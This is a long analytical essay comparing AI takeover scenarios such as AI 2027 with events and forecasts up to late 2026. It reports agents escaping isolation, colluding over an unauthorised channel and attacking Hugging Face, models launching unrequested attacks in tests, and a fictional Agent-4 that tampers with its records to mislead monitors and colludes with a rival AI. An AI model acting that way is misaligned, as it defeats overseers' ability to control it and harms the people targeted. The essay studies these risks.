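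Leaving out rare events can change a story's ending as well as its details. A serious accident that frightened governments into acting might be unlikely in any given month but quite likely over several years. A writer who chooses the most likely events for each month will leave it out and show a society that never gets a warning, which is close to what Kraus found unrealistic about the Sable story. The writer will also leave out wars or financial crises that might have helped the AI by distracting people at the worst moment. Without an estimate of how common each kind of surprise is, nobody can say whether leaving them all out makes the AI's success look too likely or not likely enough.

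Durations have a similar problem. Suppose a takeover has five stages, and the time each takes follows a lognormal distribution, a common model for durations, which can't be negative but can be far longer than expected. If each stage has a median of one year and a sigma (a measure of spread) of 0.8, it has about a two-thirds chance of taking between five and a half months and a little over two years. Its most likely duration, the mode, is e^(−0.64) = 0.53 years, or just over six months. The mode is shorter than the median because the long delays are spread thinly over many possible lengths.

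A writer who gives each of the five stages its most likely duration will finish the story in 5 × 0.53 = 2.6 years. But if the stages are independent, the most likely total is about 5.4 years, the median is about 6.3, and the chance of finishing within 2.6 years is less than 3%. The total is usually longer because a stage with a median of one year can finish at most a year earlier than that, but it can finish several years later. With five stages, at least one will often run very late.

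The size of the gap depends on the stages being independent. If a single cause, such as the speed of AI research, lengthened or shortened them all in the same proportion, the most likely total would be 2.6 years, though the median would be five. The truth is probably in between, since faster research would speed up several stages but wouldn't make concrete set faster. The problem applies only to dates that come from adding up stages, whereas the *AI 2027* team thought that 2027 was close to the most likely year for the takeoff as a whole.

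If a writer sets the length of a scenario by adding up the most likely duration of each step, people in the story may have less than half the time they would probably have in reality to notice what was happening. The AI also has less time to prepare, so a more realistic pace would help whichever side used the extra years better.

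## How scenarios have compared with events so far

Bostrom's outline has no dates, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't commit to theirs, so little in either scenario can be checked against events. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues put dates on almost everything in *AI 2027*, and by November 2026 many of those dates had passed. Kokotajlo had earlier written a similar story covering the years up to 2026.

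### Kokotajlo's 2021 story

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. He wrote it one year at a time, much as he later wrote *AI 2027*.

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader of the essay scored 35 of its predictions.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
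| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

An evaluator judged more than half of Kokotajlo's predictions correct, but the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The evaluator also rated how hard each prediction had been to make, and rated every wrong one speculative or harder.

The scoring took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so another grader might have reached a different total. Some of the predictions, such as "the hype is building", are so vague that they would be hard to mark wrong. The evaluator also changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*, who had not checked them all. The evaluator ranked the prediction that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024 among the most impressive hits. The editor Clara Collier, who went through the essay with Kokotajlo for the magazine *Asterisk*, thought that some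 companies had trained such models. Her interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), also covers 2025 and early 2026, but Kokotajlo largely graded himself for those years.

His best predictions were about how the technology would develop. He expected that by 2023, AI companies would earn back their training costs within about a year. He expected models to write "notes to self" while working out an answer, which is close to what researchers now call chain of thought. He also expected developers to make models more useful by running them for longer, in groups that check one another's work. He predicted that capable AI agents would arrive in 2025.

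He expected companies to produce those agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research problems. He predicted the outcome but not how it would come about, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares say a forecaster should expect. This success shows that a story can get a detail wrong and still reach the right conclusion, though it doesn't show that takeover is equally predictable.

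His predictions about society were less accurate. He imagined a flood of AI propaganda that would divide the internet, with liberals and conservatives using entirely separate technology by 2026. He told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, though the effect of bots on opinion is hard to measure. He also expected new factories to ease the shortage of AI chips in 2024, but the shortage got worse. The outside evaluator also had the impression that the technical predictions were generally more accurate than those about society.

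Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like* doesn't depict an AI takeover. In its version of 2024, AIs don't carry out any clever deceptions, so people get no obvious warning. The essay's track record is therefore evidence of how well Kokotajlo judges AI progress, but only indirect evidence about the later parts of *AI 2027*, which are mostly about governments, factories and armies.

### The authors' grades for *AI 2027*

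The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published its first grades of the scenario in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The grades use a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion that June. OpenAI reached that value in October, taking six months instead of two, so the multiplier is about a third.

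| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The coding prediction was further off than it looks, because the best score was already 72% when the team made it. The score then rose 2.5 points instead of the expected 13, about a fifth as much. Other forecasters also overestimated progress in a survey, predicting 88% by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 81%.

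The team judged that reality had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure it reached by grouping the predictions into categories and averaging the categories. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. The team preferred the lower figure because seven of its 15 predictions concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule, and it thought measures of what AI can do were more informative. This choice counts in the team's favour, since it could reasonably have reported a higher score.

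A single multiplier still leaves out a lot. In an exchange on the website Second Thoughts, a critic pointed to a score of only 17% for "uplift", or how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the *AI 2027* team replied that the score was low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. If uplift started lower than they had thought, it could be far below the scenario's level even while growing at the expected rate.

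The AI Futures Project also graded the story's descriptions of the world and judged most to be on schedule. As in the story, agents became popular with programmers but struggled to attract other users. Some passages were easy to get right because they described things that were already true when the scenario came out. The group may have been wrong about misbehaviour. It had expected no unprompted incident in 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", though users had partly provoked it.

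Not every outside review was harsher. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reviewed the scenario's predictions for mid-2025 and found that events were only about a month behind. The reviewer added that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the team's estimate of the pace of events from 65% of the scenario's pace to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged. Some of the change came from a new list of predictions. The team had removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including one on coding that had missed badly, though it also removed predictions about computing power for late 2025, when computing power was mostly on pace. The rise is therefore not a clean measure of AI catching up with the scenario.

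By then the AI Futures Project could also check the story against events in the middle of 2026, and it was less accurate for that period. In the chapter "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority. As far as the project could tell, this hadn't happened. It had also expected the leading company's security to be good enough to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. It decided that real companies hadn't reached that level, because Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against their own AI agents. Its largest numerical error was overestimating how much the public would care about AI. Concern hadn't risen at all in the survey it had chosen as the measure.

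Revenue has continued to grow quickly. The scenario has the leading company at $55 billion a year during 2026. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), OpenAI went from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If that is right, Anthropic reached the scenario's figure at least five months before the end of 2026.

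Kokotajlo uses the multiplier to predict dates. In the story, AI takes over all coding at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. At 65% of that pace, 21 months becomes 32, so the takeoff would start in late 2027 and finish in mid-2029. This method assumes that the story has the right events in the right order and is wrong only about their timing. The multiplier is calculated from the part of the story that has already gone roughly as written, so it can't be used to predict whether something the story leaves out will stop progress.

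### What the year 2027 meant

Many readers took the title "AI 2027" to mean that its authors expected superintelligence in 2027. For most of them, 2027 was only close to the most likely year, and their median estimates were later. The superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 in the story, but Lifland's median for it was 2030.

An uneventful 2027 would be only weak evidence against a forecaster who gave a takeoff as fast as the story's a 20% chance, which is roughly how Scott Alexander suggested reading the story. Suppose a sceptic gave it 2%, and a reader starts out thinking the two are equally likely to be right. If 2027 passes without a takeoff, the reader's confidence in the first forecaster should fall from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.98), or about 45%. If the takeoff happens, it should rise to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.02), or about 91%.

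The authors have much more to gain than to lose from what happens in 2027. This isn't dishonest, since the same is true of anyone who gives an unlikely-sounding event a moderate chance. But readers therefore need other ways to check the forecast, and the obvious one is to examine the model behind it.

### The dispute over the timelines model

In June 2025 titotal, the physicist who had examined Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example, published a long critique of that model. The critique focused on the model's use of superexponential growth in task length, in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

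If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less, then n doublings take 60 × (1 − 0.9^n) months. Ten doublings take 39 months and twenty take 53. An AI that starts with a task length a thousand times shorter therefore needs twenty doublings instead of ten, which adds only 14 months, compared with 60 if every doubling took six months. On a curve like this, AI's current ability hardly affects the arrival date, which the forecaster has more or less fixed by choosing how fast the doubling times shrink. Titotal also objected that the curve, run backwards, did not match the abilities of earlier models.

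Lifland replied that the case for superexponential growth was that an AI better than the best humans would have no limit on task length, and had never been that it fitted past data. That is a sensible reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how sharp it is, and the forecast date depends on both. The AI Futures Project conceded much of this in August 2026, when it listed disagreement about superexponential growth among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from task length, because different views can lead to vastly different dates.

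Titotal also noticed that a graph the team had shared did not show what its model predicted. The team acknowledged the error, which affected how its forecast was graded. By February 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, the length of coding task that AI could complete 80% of the time was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the actual model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. On this measure, AI was slightly ahead of the model's schedule, although the graph made it look well behind. The correction makes the forecast look better, but the model dates from before the results, so the team didn't invent the better curve afterwards.

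The model's median date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for undiscovered mistakes. The team replaced the model in December 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

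The forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027. Some of this reflected new measurements, but Kokotajlo had also cut his estimate of how long a task such an AI would need to be able to complete from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. With task length doubling every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

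By August the team had two more methods, one based on revenue and the other on how much faster programmers work with AI. In the simplest version of the second, the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) doubles at a constant rate until AI can replace the programmers. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final speed-up of 20. On those estimates, the extra speed would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and AI would be able to replace the programmers in May 2028.

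The date depends heavily on the starting speed-up, which nobody knows well. METR, which measures task length, found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study it thought was biased downwards. In a survey, Anthropic's staff put theirs at about 4. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029, and starting from 4 gives September 2027.

Kokotajlo was encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates, but the same people chose the inputs to each, so the methods are less independent than they look. The team admitted in the same post that it might have been biased towards confirming its existing beliefs. Its members also still disagreed. In August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, and Lifland thought there was a 10% chance that it would take until after 2070.

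### The evidence of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They estimated that AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

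Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%. They all now thought that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

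In February, the team estimated that AI's contribution to AI research was far behind the scenario, and nine months later they estimated that it was well ahead. The acceleration may have been sudden, or the earlier estimate may have been too low or the later one too high, since the team was working from rough guesses both times. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said would have helped competitors. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was helping.

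Some experienced observers took the result very seriously. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that simply extending the trend would bring superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but had no part in the report and hadn't seen the redacted passages. Paul Christiano, who in 2014 had doubted that a small group could use AI to dominate the world, said there was a reasonable chance of mass deaths or the overthrow of a government within six months. Mother Jones describes this as an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

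OpenAI's figures for its own work point to slower progress. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The agents' success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. In the *AI 2027* model, run at the speed of the story, AI succeeds 80% of the time by the end of 2026 on coding tasks that would take a person about three working weeks.

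Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the forecasts badly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the scenario's task length was more than 110 times what OpenAI and Google were reporting from inside their companies. He attributes this to the tests behind the forecasts, which use tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier.

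METR and Naam could both be right, because METR measured how fast AI was improving and Naam measured how much of the work it could do. Naam's measure is probably more relevant to the takeover story, because Agent-4 becomes dangerous by doing nearly all of the research while people can barely follow it. A company whose agents fail at most half-day tasks still needs its staff to check the work. The same figures show that AI is well behind the timeline in Joshua Clymer's story, as he expected. In that story, an AI is choosing most of its own experiments by the winter of 2025. But OpenAI's success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, so its researchers may not stay this involved for long.

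### Agents outside their limits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

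METR investigated separately and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Several steps in the takeover stories now have real counterparts. Agents escaped the environment meant to contain them, as Sable does. They also cooperated in large numbers without permission, which had seemed one of the weaker points in Holden Karnofsky's argument that AIs could win by force of numbers. Their developer learned what they had done only after the victim announced the attack, so it is now easier to believe that an AI company might not know what its models are doing.

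The motive was different. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Nothing in its account suggests that they wanted money, influence or a permanent base of their own. This looks like the more ordinary form of misalignment, in which an AI pursues an imperfect stand-in for what its developers want. It also gives some support to Bostrom's argument that a harmless goal can give an AI reason to do harmful things. But these agents needed information for one test, and an AI that wants to do well on a test has no obvious need to control the world's factories.

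The agents in July also didn't behave like Agent-4, which stays inside its company because discovery could turn people against it. When the July agents were discovered, OpenAI moved to contain them. Some of its researchers then switched to safety work, and OpenAI reported that the time spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, with much of the growth after the incident. The company also paused some training. People may react less to the next incident, but this reaction is some evidence for Kraus's complaint that the Sable story leaves out how the world would respond to early accidents.

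A single incident can show that something is possible, but not how often it would happen. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the rate of one kind of overreach by giving agents a task in a simulated environment and recording whether they attacked targets outside the task. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), an early version of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, completed an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

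OpenAI had switched off some of Astra's safeguards for these tests, so the rate for the public version could be much lower. The targets were also simulated, and a model might not do the same to real ones, though the July agents did attack a real company. The increase from one model to the next is more worrying than either number, because better models should overreach less if overreach is just a sign of clumsiness.

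### Control and industry

The later steps of the stories have no such record.

| Step in the stories | Closest event by November 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most AI research | METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed | Research without people: OpenAI's agents still fail at most half-day tasks |
| AI brings in large sums of money | Revenue in the tens of billions of dollars | The money belongs to the companies, not to the AIs |
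| AI acts against its developer's wishes | The attack on Hugging Face | Any sign that the agents were after lasting power |
| AI keeps control when people try to take it back | None; OpenAI moved to contain its agents | The whole step |
| Machines build and run an economy without people | None | The whole step |

Success on the first three rows makes takeover more likely, because an AI has to be capable before it can take over. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance of AI far more capable than people, and a 10% chance of takeover if it arrives. The overall chance of takeover is 5%. If events convince the reader that such AI is certain to arrive, that doubles to 10%. But the reader has learned nothing about the chance of takeover once such AI exists, which is what believers and sceptics mostly disagree about. Someone who puts that chance at 90% and someone who puts it at 1% would both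 have expected better coding agents and higher revenue.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a similar objection to an earlier step. He argues that evidence that AI is speeding up AI research doesn't show that an AI that is superhuman at research would soon be superhuman at everything else. People who expect a long wait think progress in other fields will depend on collecting real-world data, and METR's report didn't examine that. He adds that Anthropic may have sped up partly by giving its researchers more computing power for experiments.

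A good record could still be a reason to trust the forecaster on untested matters. Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his earlier success should increase her trust in *AI 2027*, and he answered "not zero, but not infinite either". He pointed out that the 2021 story covers a few changes in technology, from models that predict text to agents that act, while *AI 2027* covers several more, including an intelligence explosion.

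How far to trust the untested steps also depends on whether they resemble the ones Kokotajlo got right. He did best on what AI developers would try next, a subject he knew well. He did worse on propaganda, the Chinese government and how quickly anyone could build chip factories. Kokotajlo denies that he is generally too optimistic about the physical world. He told Collier that chip factories were one case among many, that he had correctly predicted no self-driving cars, and that he had underestimated how many people would use chatbots. But the last example is about software, and chip factories are the closest of the three to the production of a million new robots a month that *AI 2027* requires by the end of 2028.

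## What changes if there are rival AIs of comparable ability

Bostrom's takeover scenario assumes one AI with no equals, and the Sable story has only one AI of its kind. In practice, AI companies' systems have been much closer in ability. Rival AIs could stop a takeover by exposing a dangerous AI, defending people against it, or being strong enough to make an attack too risky, but they could also join the takeover.

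### How far ahead a lead puts the leader

Bostrom's test is whether the leading AI developer's head start over the next one is long compared with the takeoff. According to Katja Grace's summary of his argument, the leading projects in some past technologies were a few months to a few years ahead. A developer six months behind would go through nearly all of a ten-year takeoff alongside the leader, but would start a two-week takeoff only after the leader had finished.

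Suppose that a single number describes an AI's ability, and that this number doubles at a steady rate. Then:

leader's ability ÷ follower's ability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Ability doubles every | A two-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Four months | 1.4 |
| Month | 4 |
| Week | About 400 |

The length of tasks that AI can complete has recently been doubling about every four months, so the first row is closest to the present. An AI 1.4 times as able as its rival would have to take the rival seriously. The effect of a 400-fold lead in a conflict is harder to judge. Ability has no natural unit, so an AI that can handle tasks 400 times as long isn't necessarily 400 times as hard to defeat.

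Paul Christiano thought a billion-dollar team would need a roughly 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That is about 13 doublings, so a team with a two-month lead would have to double its productivity every four or five days. A company that spends $40 billion a year, about what OpenAI was earning by August 2026, starts out 40 times as big. It would need only a 250-fold jump, which with the same lead means doubling about every eight days.

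In the discussion under Grace's summary, Christiano said that if the ability to do AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thought such an abrupt change was not too likely, and that clearer communication could make it even less likely.

A lead is also temporary if there is a limit to how able an AI can become. A follower two months behind would reach that limit two months after the leader, so the leader would have only those two months to make its advantage permanent. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, but robot production doesn't reach a million a month until the end of 2028. A rival two months behind would have its own superintelligence by February 2028, long before production reached that rate. The leader could still use its two months for things that don't need factories,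 such as breaking into the rival's computers or persuading the government to shut the rival down.

### How long the leads have been

*AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's competitors 3 to 9 months behind it. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated the real lead among the top American companies at 0 to 2 months. One reader commented that it no longer made sense to call any company the leader, because the companies had focused on different things and were ahead in different areas.

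In the story, nine months pass between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. The team imagined leads of between a third of that period and all of it, while a two-month lead is about a fifth. The real takeoff may also be slower. Eli Lifland told AXRP that his median for this stage is two years, with about a 20% chance that it takes ten years or more. A two-month lead is a twelfth of two years, so by Bostrom's test a single winner looks less likely than it did when the team started writing.

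These estimates depend on what outsiders can see, and a company might be further ahead in private. Lifland thinks a close race makes a large hidden gap less likely. But he also expects advantages to grow as AI gets more capable, so a small lead could become a large one.

An AI company's lead could grow because better AI makes better use of the same chips. Suppose an hour on a chip earns the leader $4 and its rival $1. Both gain if the rival rents its chips to the leader for $2 an hour, and the leader can then use them to pull further ahead. A rival that understood this could refuse, but its investors might prefer the money. Governments could also widen the gap. Lifland said that if officials relied on one company's AI for everything, that company could probably crush competitors whose AI was nearly as good.

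### The case that rivals prevent takeover

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about sudden takeoff in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a single project's AI might improve itself so quickly that it would leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements in many places. He thought each project would make only a few of them and so would do better by trading and copying than by working alone, which would make the whole field advance together. He pointed out that farming and industry both made economic growth much faster without giving one tribe or one factory control of the world.

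Much of their disagreement was about whether one insight into AI design could have an enormous effect. Grace quotes Hanson, who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, as saying that he never saw the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference. He said that "getting lots of detail right" mattered more.

Events have given both some support. Almost all of today's leading models use the transformer, a general design that Google researchers published in 2017, so a single idea did matter a great deal. But other developers soon adopted it, and Google didn't get a lasting lead. The record so far supports Hanson on who benefits from a breakthrough. It comes mostly from years when people did the research, though, and Yudkowsky was arguing about what would happen once AI did it.

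If there are several powerful AIs, people might use some to check the others. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler questioned the usual picture of advanced AI as one mind pursuing its own goals. His later *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, in the newsletter AI Prospects, suggests dividing large projects among many systems. Some would compete to propose plans, and others would compete to find faults in them. People would choose a plan with AI advice, specialised systems would carry it out in small steps, and further systems would monitor the results. People wouldn't have to trust any single system, as long as the systems didn't collude.

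Drexler argues that collusion depends on conditions that designers can control:

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Any system can talk to any other | Information flows only through narrow channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can't easily observe |
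| All of them know the situation | Each knows only what its task requires |

Many independent AI critics could expose a deceptive plan even if each one is unlikely to report it. To use invented numbers, suppose each critic has a 10% chance of reporting the plan, independently of the others. Ten critics would all fail to report it about 35% of the time, and fifty would all fail about 0.5% of the time. But if the fifty are copies of a single model that has learned to keep quiet, they are no better than one.

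OpenBrain in *AI 2027* creates most of the conditions in the left-hand column, since it runs 300,000 copies of the same model and lets them work together. Real companies also run many copies of one model, because training another is expensive. Keeping AIs apart may be harder than Drexler suggests. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, communicated even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Drexler's argument is strongest for systems that answer one question at a time and then start afresh, and weaker for agents that work for days, remember what they have done and deal with other agents.

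In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

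Buterin applies this to the biological attack in the race ending. Cleaner air might cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, telling people immediately that they are infected might cut it another threefold, and strengthening their immune systems might cut it by a further factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce spread by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so an 18-fold reduction would just about stop it. Consensus-1's weapon is harder to stop because it spreads unnoticed until a chemical spray triggers it. If nobody could tell who was infected, the threefold reduction would disappear and the total would fall to 6. Buterin therefore also wants constant genetic sequencing of the environment, which could reveal a new virus before anyone fell ill.

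Buterin doesn't expect people to win such a war cleanly. He thinks a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. He is similarly hopeful about hacking, because developers with good AI could find the bugs in their software before releasing it. He wants people to have their own AI, running on their own devices and loyal to them, to protect them against manipulation. It could help even if it were somewhat weaker than the manipulator.

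He acknowledges that the defences work only if Consensus-1 doesn't control the people and AIs who run them. In *AI 2027* that condition has probably failed by the end of 2027, two and a half years before the biological attack. Better air filters might save lives in 2030, but they wouldn't give control back to anyone. That would require an independent AI to exist while the leading AI could still be stopped.

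### Whether a good rival would arrive in time

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a company with an aligned AI could prepare for any particular attack quickly enough, but he doubts such a company would exist. He thinks a six-month lead is probably too long, because the stronger AI could think of an attack the defenders had missed or sabotage their preparations. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader throughout the takeoff. Even then, at least one would need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of aligning it to take more than three months.

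His team later estimated a lead of 0 to 2 months, which is well within his three months. But close competition makes the other problem worse, because if three companies are each a month apart, the leader would fall to last place by spending an extra three months on safety.

Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, replied to Kokotajlo that being six months behind might be fine, because a takeover might have to wait years for factories and other physical infrastructure. He concluded that even one company that solved alignment could make a large difference, which is a reason not to merge all the companies into a single project.

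Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about whether a misaligned AI could avoid building defences without revealing its misalignment. Davidson suggested asking human experts for their own list of the 50 most promising defences, and treating it as suspicious if the AI had left out a good one. Kokotajlo replied that people would argue about what the omission meant. OpenAI doesn't adopt every reform that outside experts recommend, and few people take that as proof of bad intentions. An AI could pay for dozens of impressive defences and neglect only the ones that would stop it.

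This is a serious problem if all the experts rely on the same AI. If there were a strong independent rival, people could ask it to build whatever the first AI had neglected, without having to prove why it was missing.

### Small differences with large effects

Yudkowsky and Soares have another reason to doubt that rivals would stay close. On the website for their book, *Why did you tell a story with only one AI* compares AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces an average of 0.98 new neutrons but explodes if each produces 1.02. After 100 generations, 1,000 neutrons would become about 130 in the first case and 7,200 in the second. Chimpanzee and human brains are also similar in many ways, but only humans built a technological civilisation. Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that AI will have to cross a similar threshold and that one AI will cross it first.

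This explains how two AIs with nearly equal test scores could have very different effects. But a follower two months behind may cross the threshold two months later, so it still matters how much the leader can gain in the meantime. If each neutron in a chain reaction produces 1.02 neutrons in the next generation, the reaction doubles in 35 generations. Over 60 days, it grows 3.3-fold if a generation lasts a day, and more than two-trillion-fold if a generation lasts an hour. A threshold could therefore explain why the takeoff would be fast, but it doesn't replace Bostrom's test.

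According to the paper, ChatGPT was basically alone in its class when it appeared. But other companies caught up, and OpenAI didn't take control of the industry.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there may be no such threshold and that many companies might improve their AIs in step. They don't think this would change the ending. They say that a story about factions of AIs would be harder to write, but that it doesn't matter much whether one AI or several carry out a plan to take power from people.

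### Why rival AIs might cooperate

Suppose two equally strong AIs want different things, and each values the world's resources in proportion to how much of them it gets. If they fight, each has an even chance of getting everything that survives. If the fighting destroys 20% of the resources, each can expect 0.5 × 80% = 40%. If they split everything peacefully, each gets 50%, so both prefer the split even though they share no goals. The split leaves people with nothing unless one of the AIs wants them to have something.

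In the discussion with Kokotajlo, the researcher Lukas Finnveden argued that if all the superintelligences were misaligned, they would probably split the resources this way. Another commenter suggested that one of them might do better by siding with people in return for 80% of the resources. In the example above, where fighting destroys a fifth of everything, it would get 80% × 80% = 64% if the alliance won. The alliance would therefore need more than about a 78% chance of winning for this to beat the 50% it would get peacefully. Finnveden doubted that humanity could credibly offer so much. Thane Ruthenis thought the more basic problem was that people couldn't check whether a superintelligence meant to keep its word, or punish it for breaking it.

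*Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares the danger to the Scramble for Africa, in which European powers with superior technology competed for a continent. They settled many rival claims by negotiation, and no African ruler took part in the Berlin Conference of 1884–85. But their rivalry helped at least one African state, Ethiopia, which bought modern weapons from several European countries and used them to defeat Italy at Adwa in 1896. Ethiopia had goods to trade and an army that could use the weapons. People could play AIs off against one another in the same way only while they had something the AIs needed.

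A more hopeful argument is that AIs might respect human property to protect themselves. On AXRP, Daniel Filan put this argument to Lifland, crediting an earlier guest, Guive Assadi. If today's AIs kill people and take their things because people are obsolete, better AIs might later do the same to them, so today's AIs would have reason to keep a system of property rights that includes people. Lifland objected that intelligence has limits, so at some point there may be no better AIs to fear. Filan thought reaching that point could take a very long time. The argument also works only if taking from people would make later AIs more likely to take from their predecessors, but AIs might instead agree to protect only one another's property.

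### Veld's scenario

Steven Veld's January 2026 scenario for the AI Futures Project gives OpenBrain two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind it. Competition makes the companies release their models sooner, so the public sees what can go wrong. In mid-2027, a NeuroMorph model makes a hospital's medication software faster by removing a safety check, and four patients die. The model had identified the danger but didn't report it to the engineers. After protests and new government oversight, NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%, while OpenBrain's stays at 3%. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research to build Elara-3, which turns out to be aligned.

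OpenBrain's Agent-4 is misaligned and expects to be caught. If it escaped on its own, it would have few chips and no allies, so it lets Chinese hackers steal it. At DeepCent it meets Deep-1, which is also misaligned, and they agree to work together because neither can win alone. In America, the government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other. Elara-3 becomes confident that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has altered its own records and draws attention to anything suspicious in Elara-3's, so the human experts can't be sure. The president orders Agent-4 shut down anyway.

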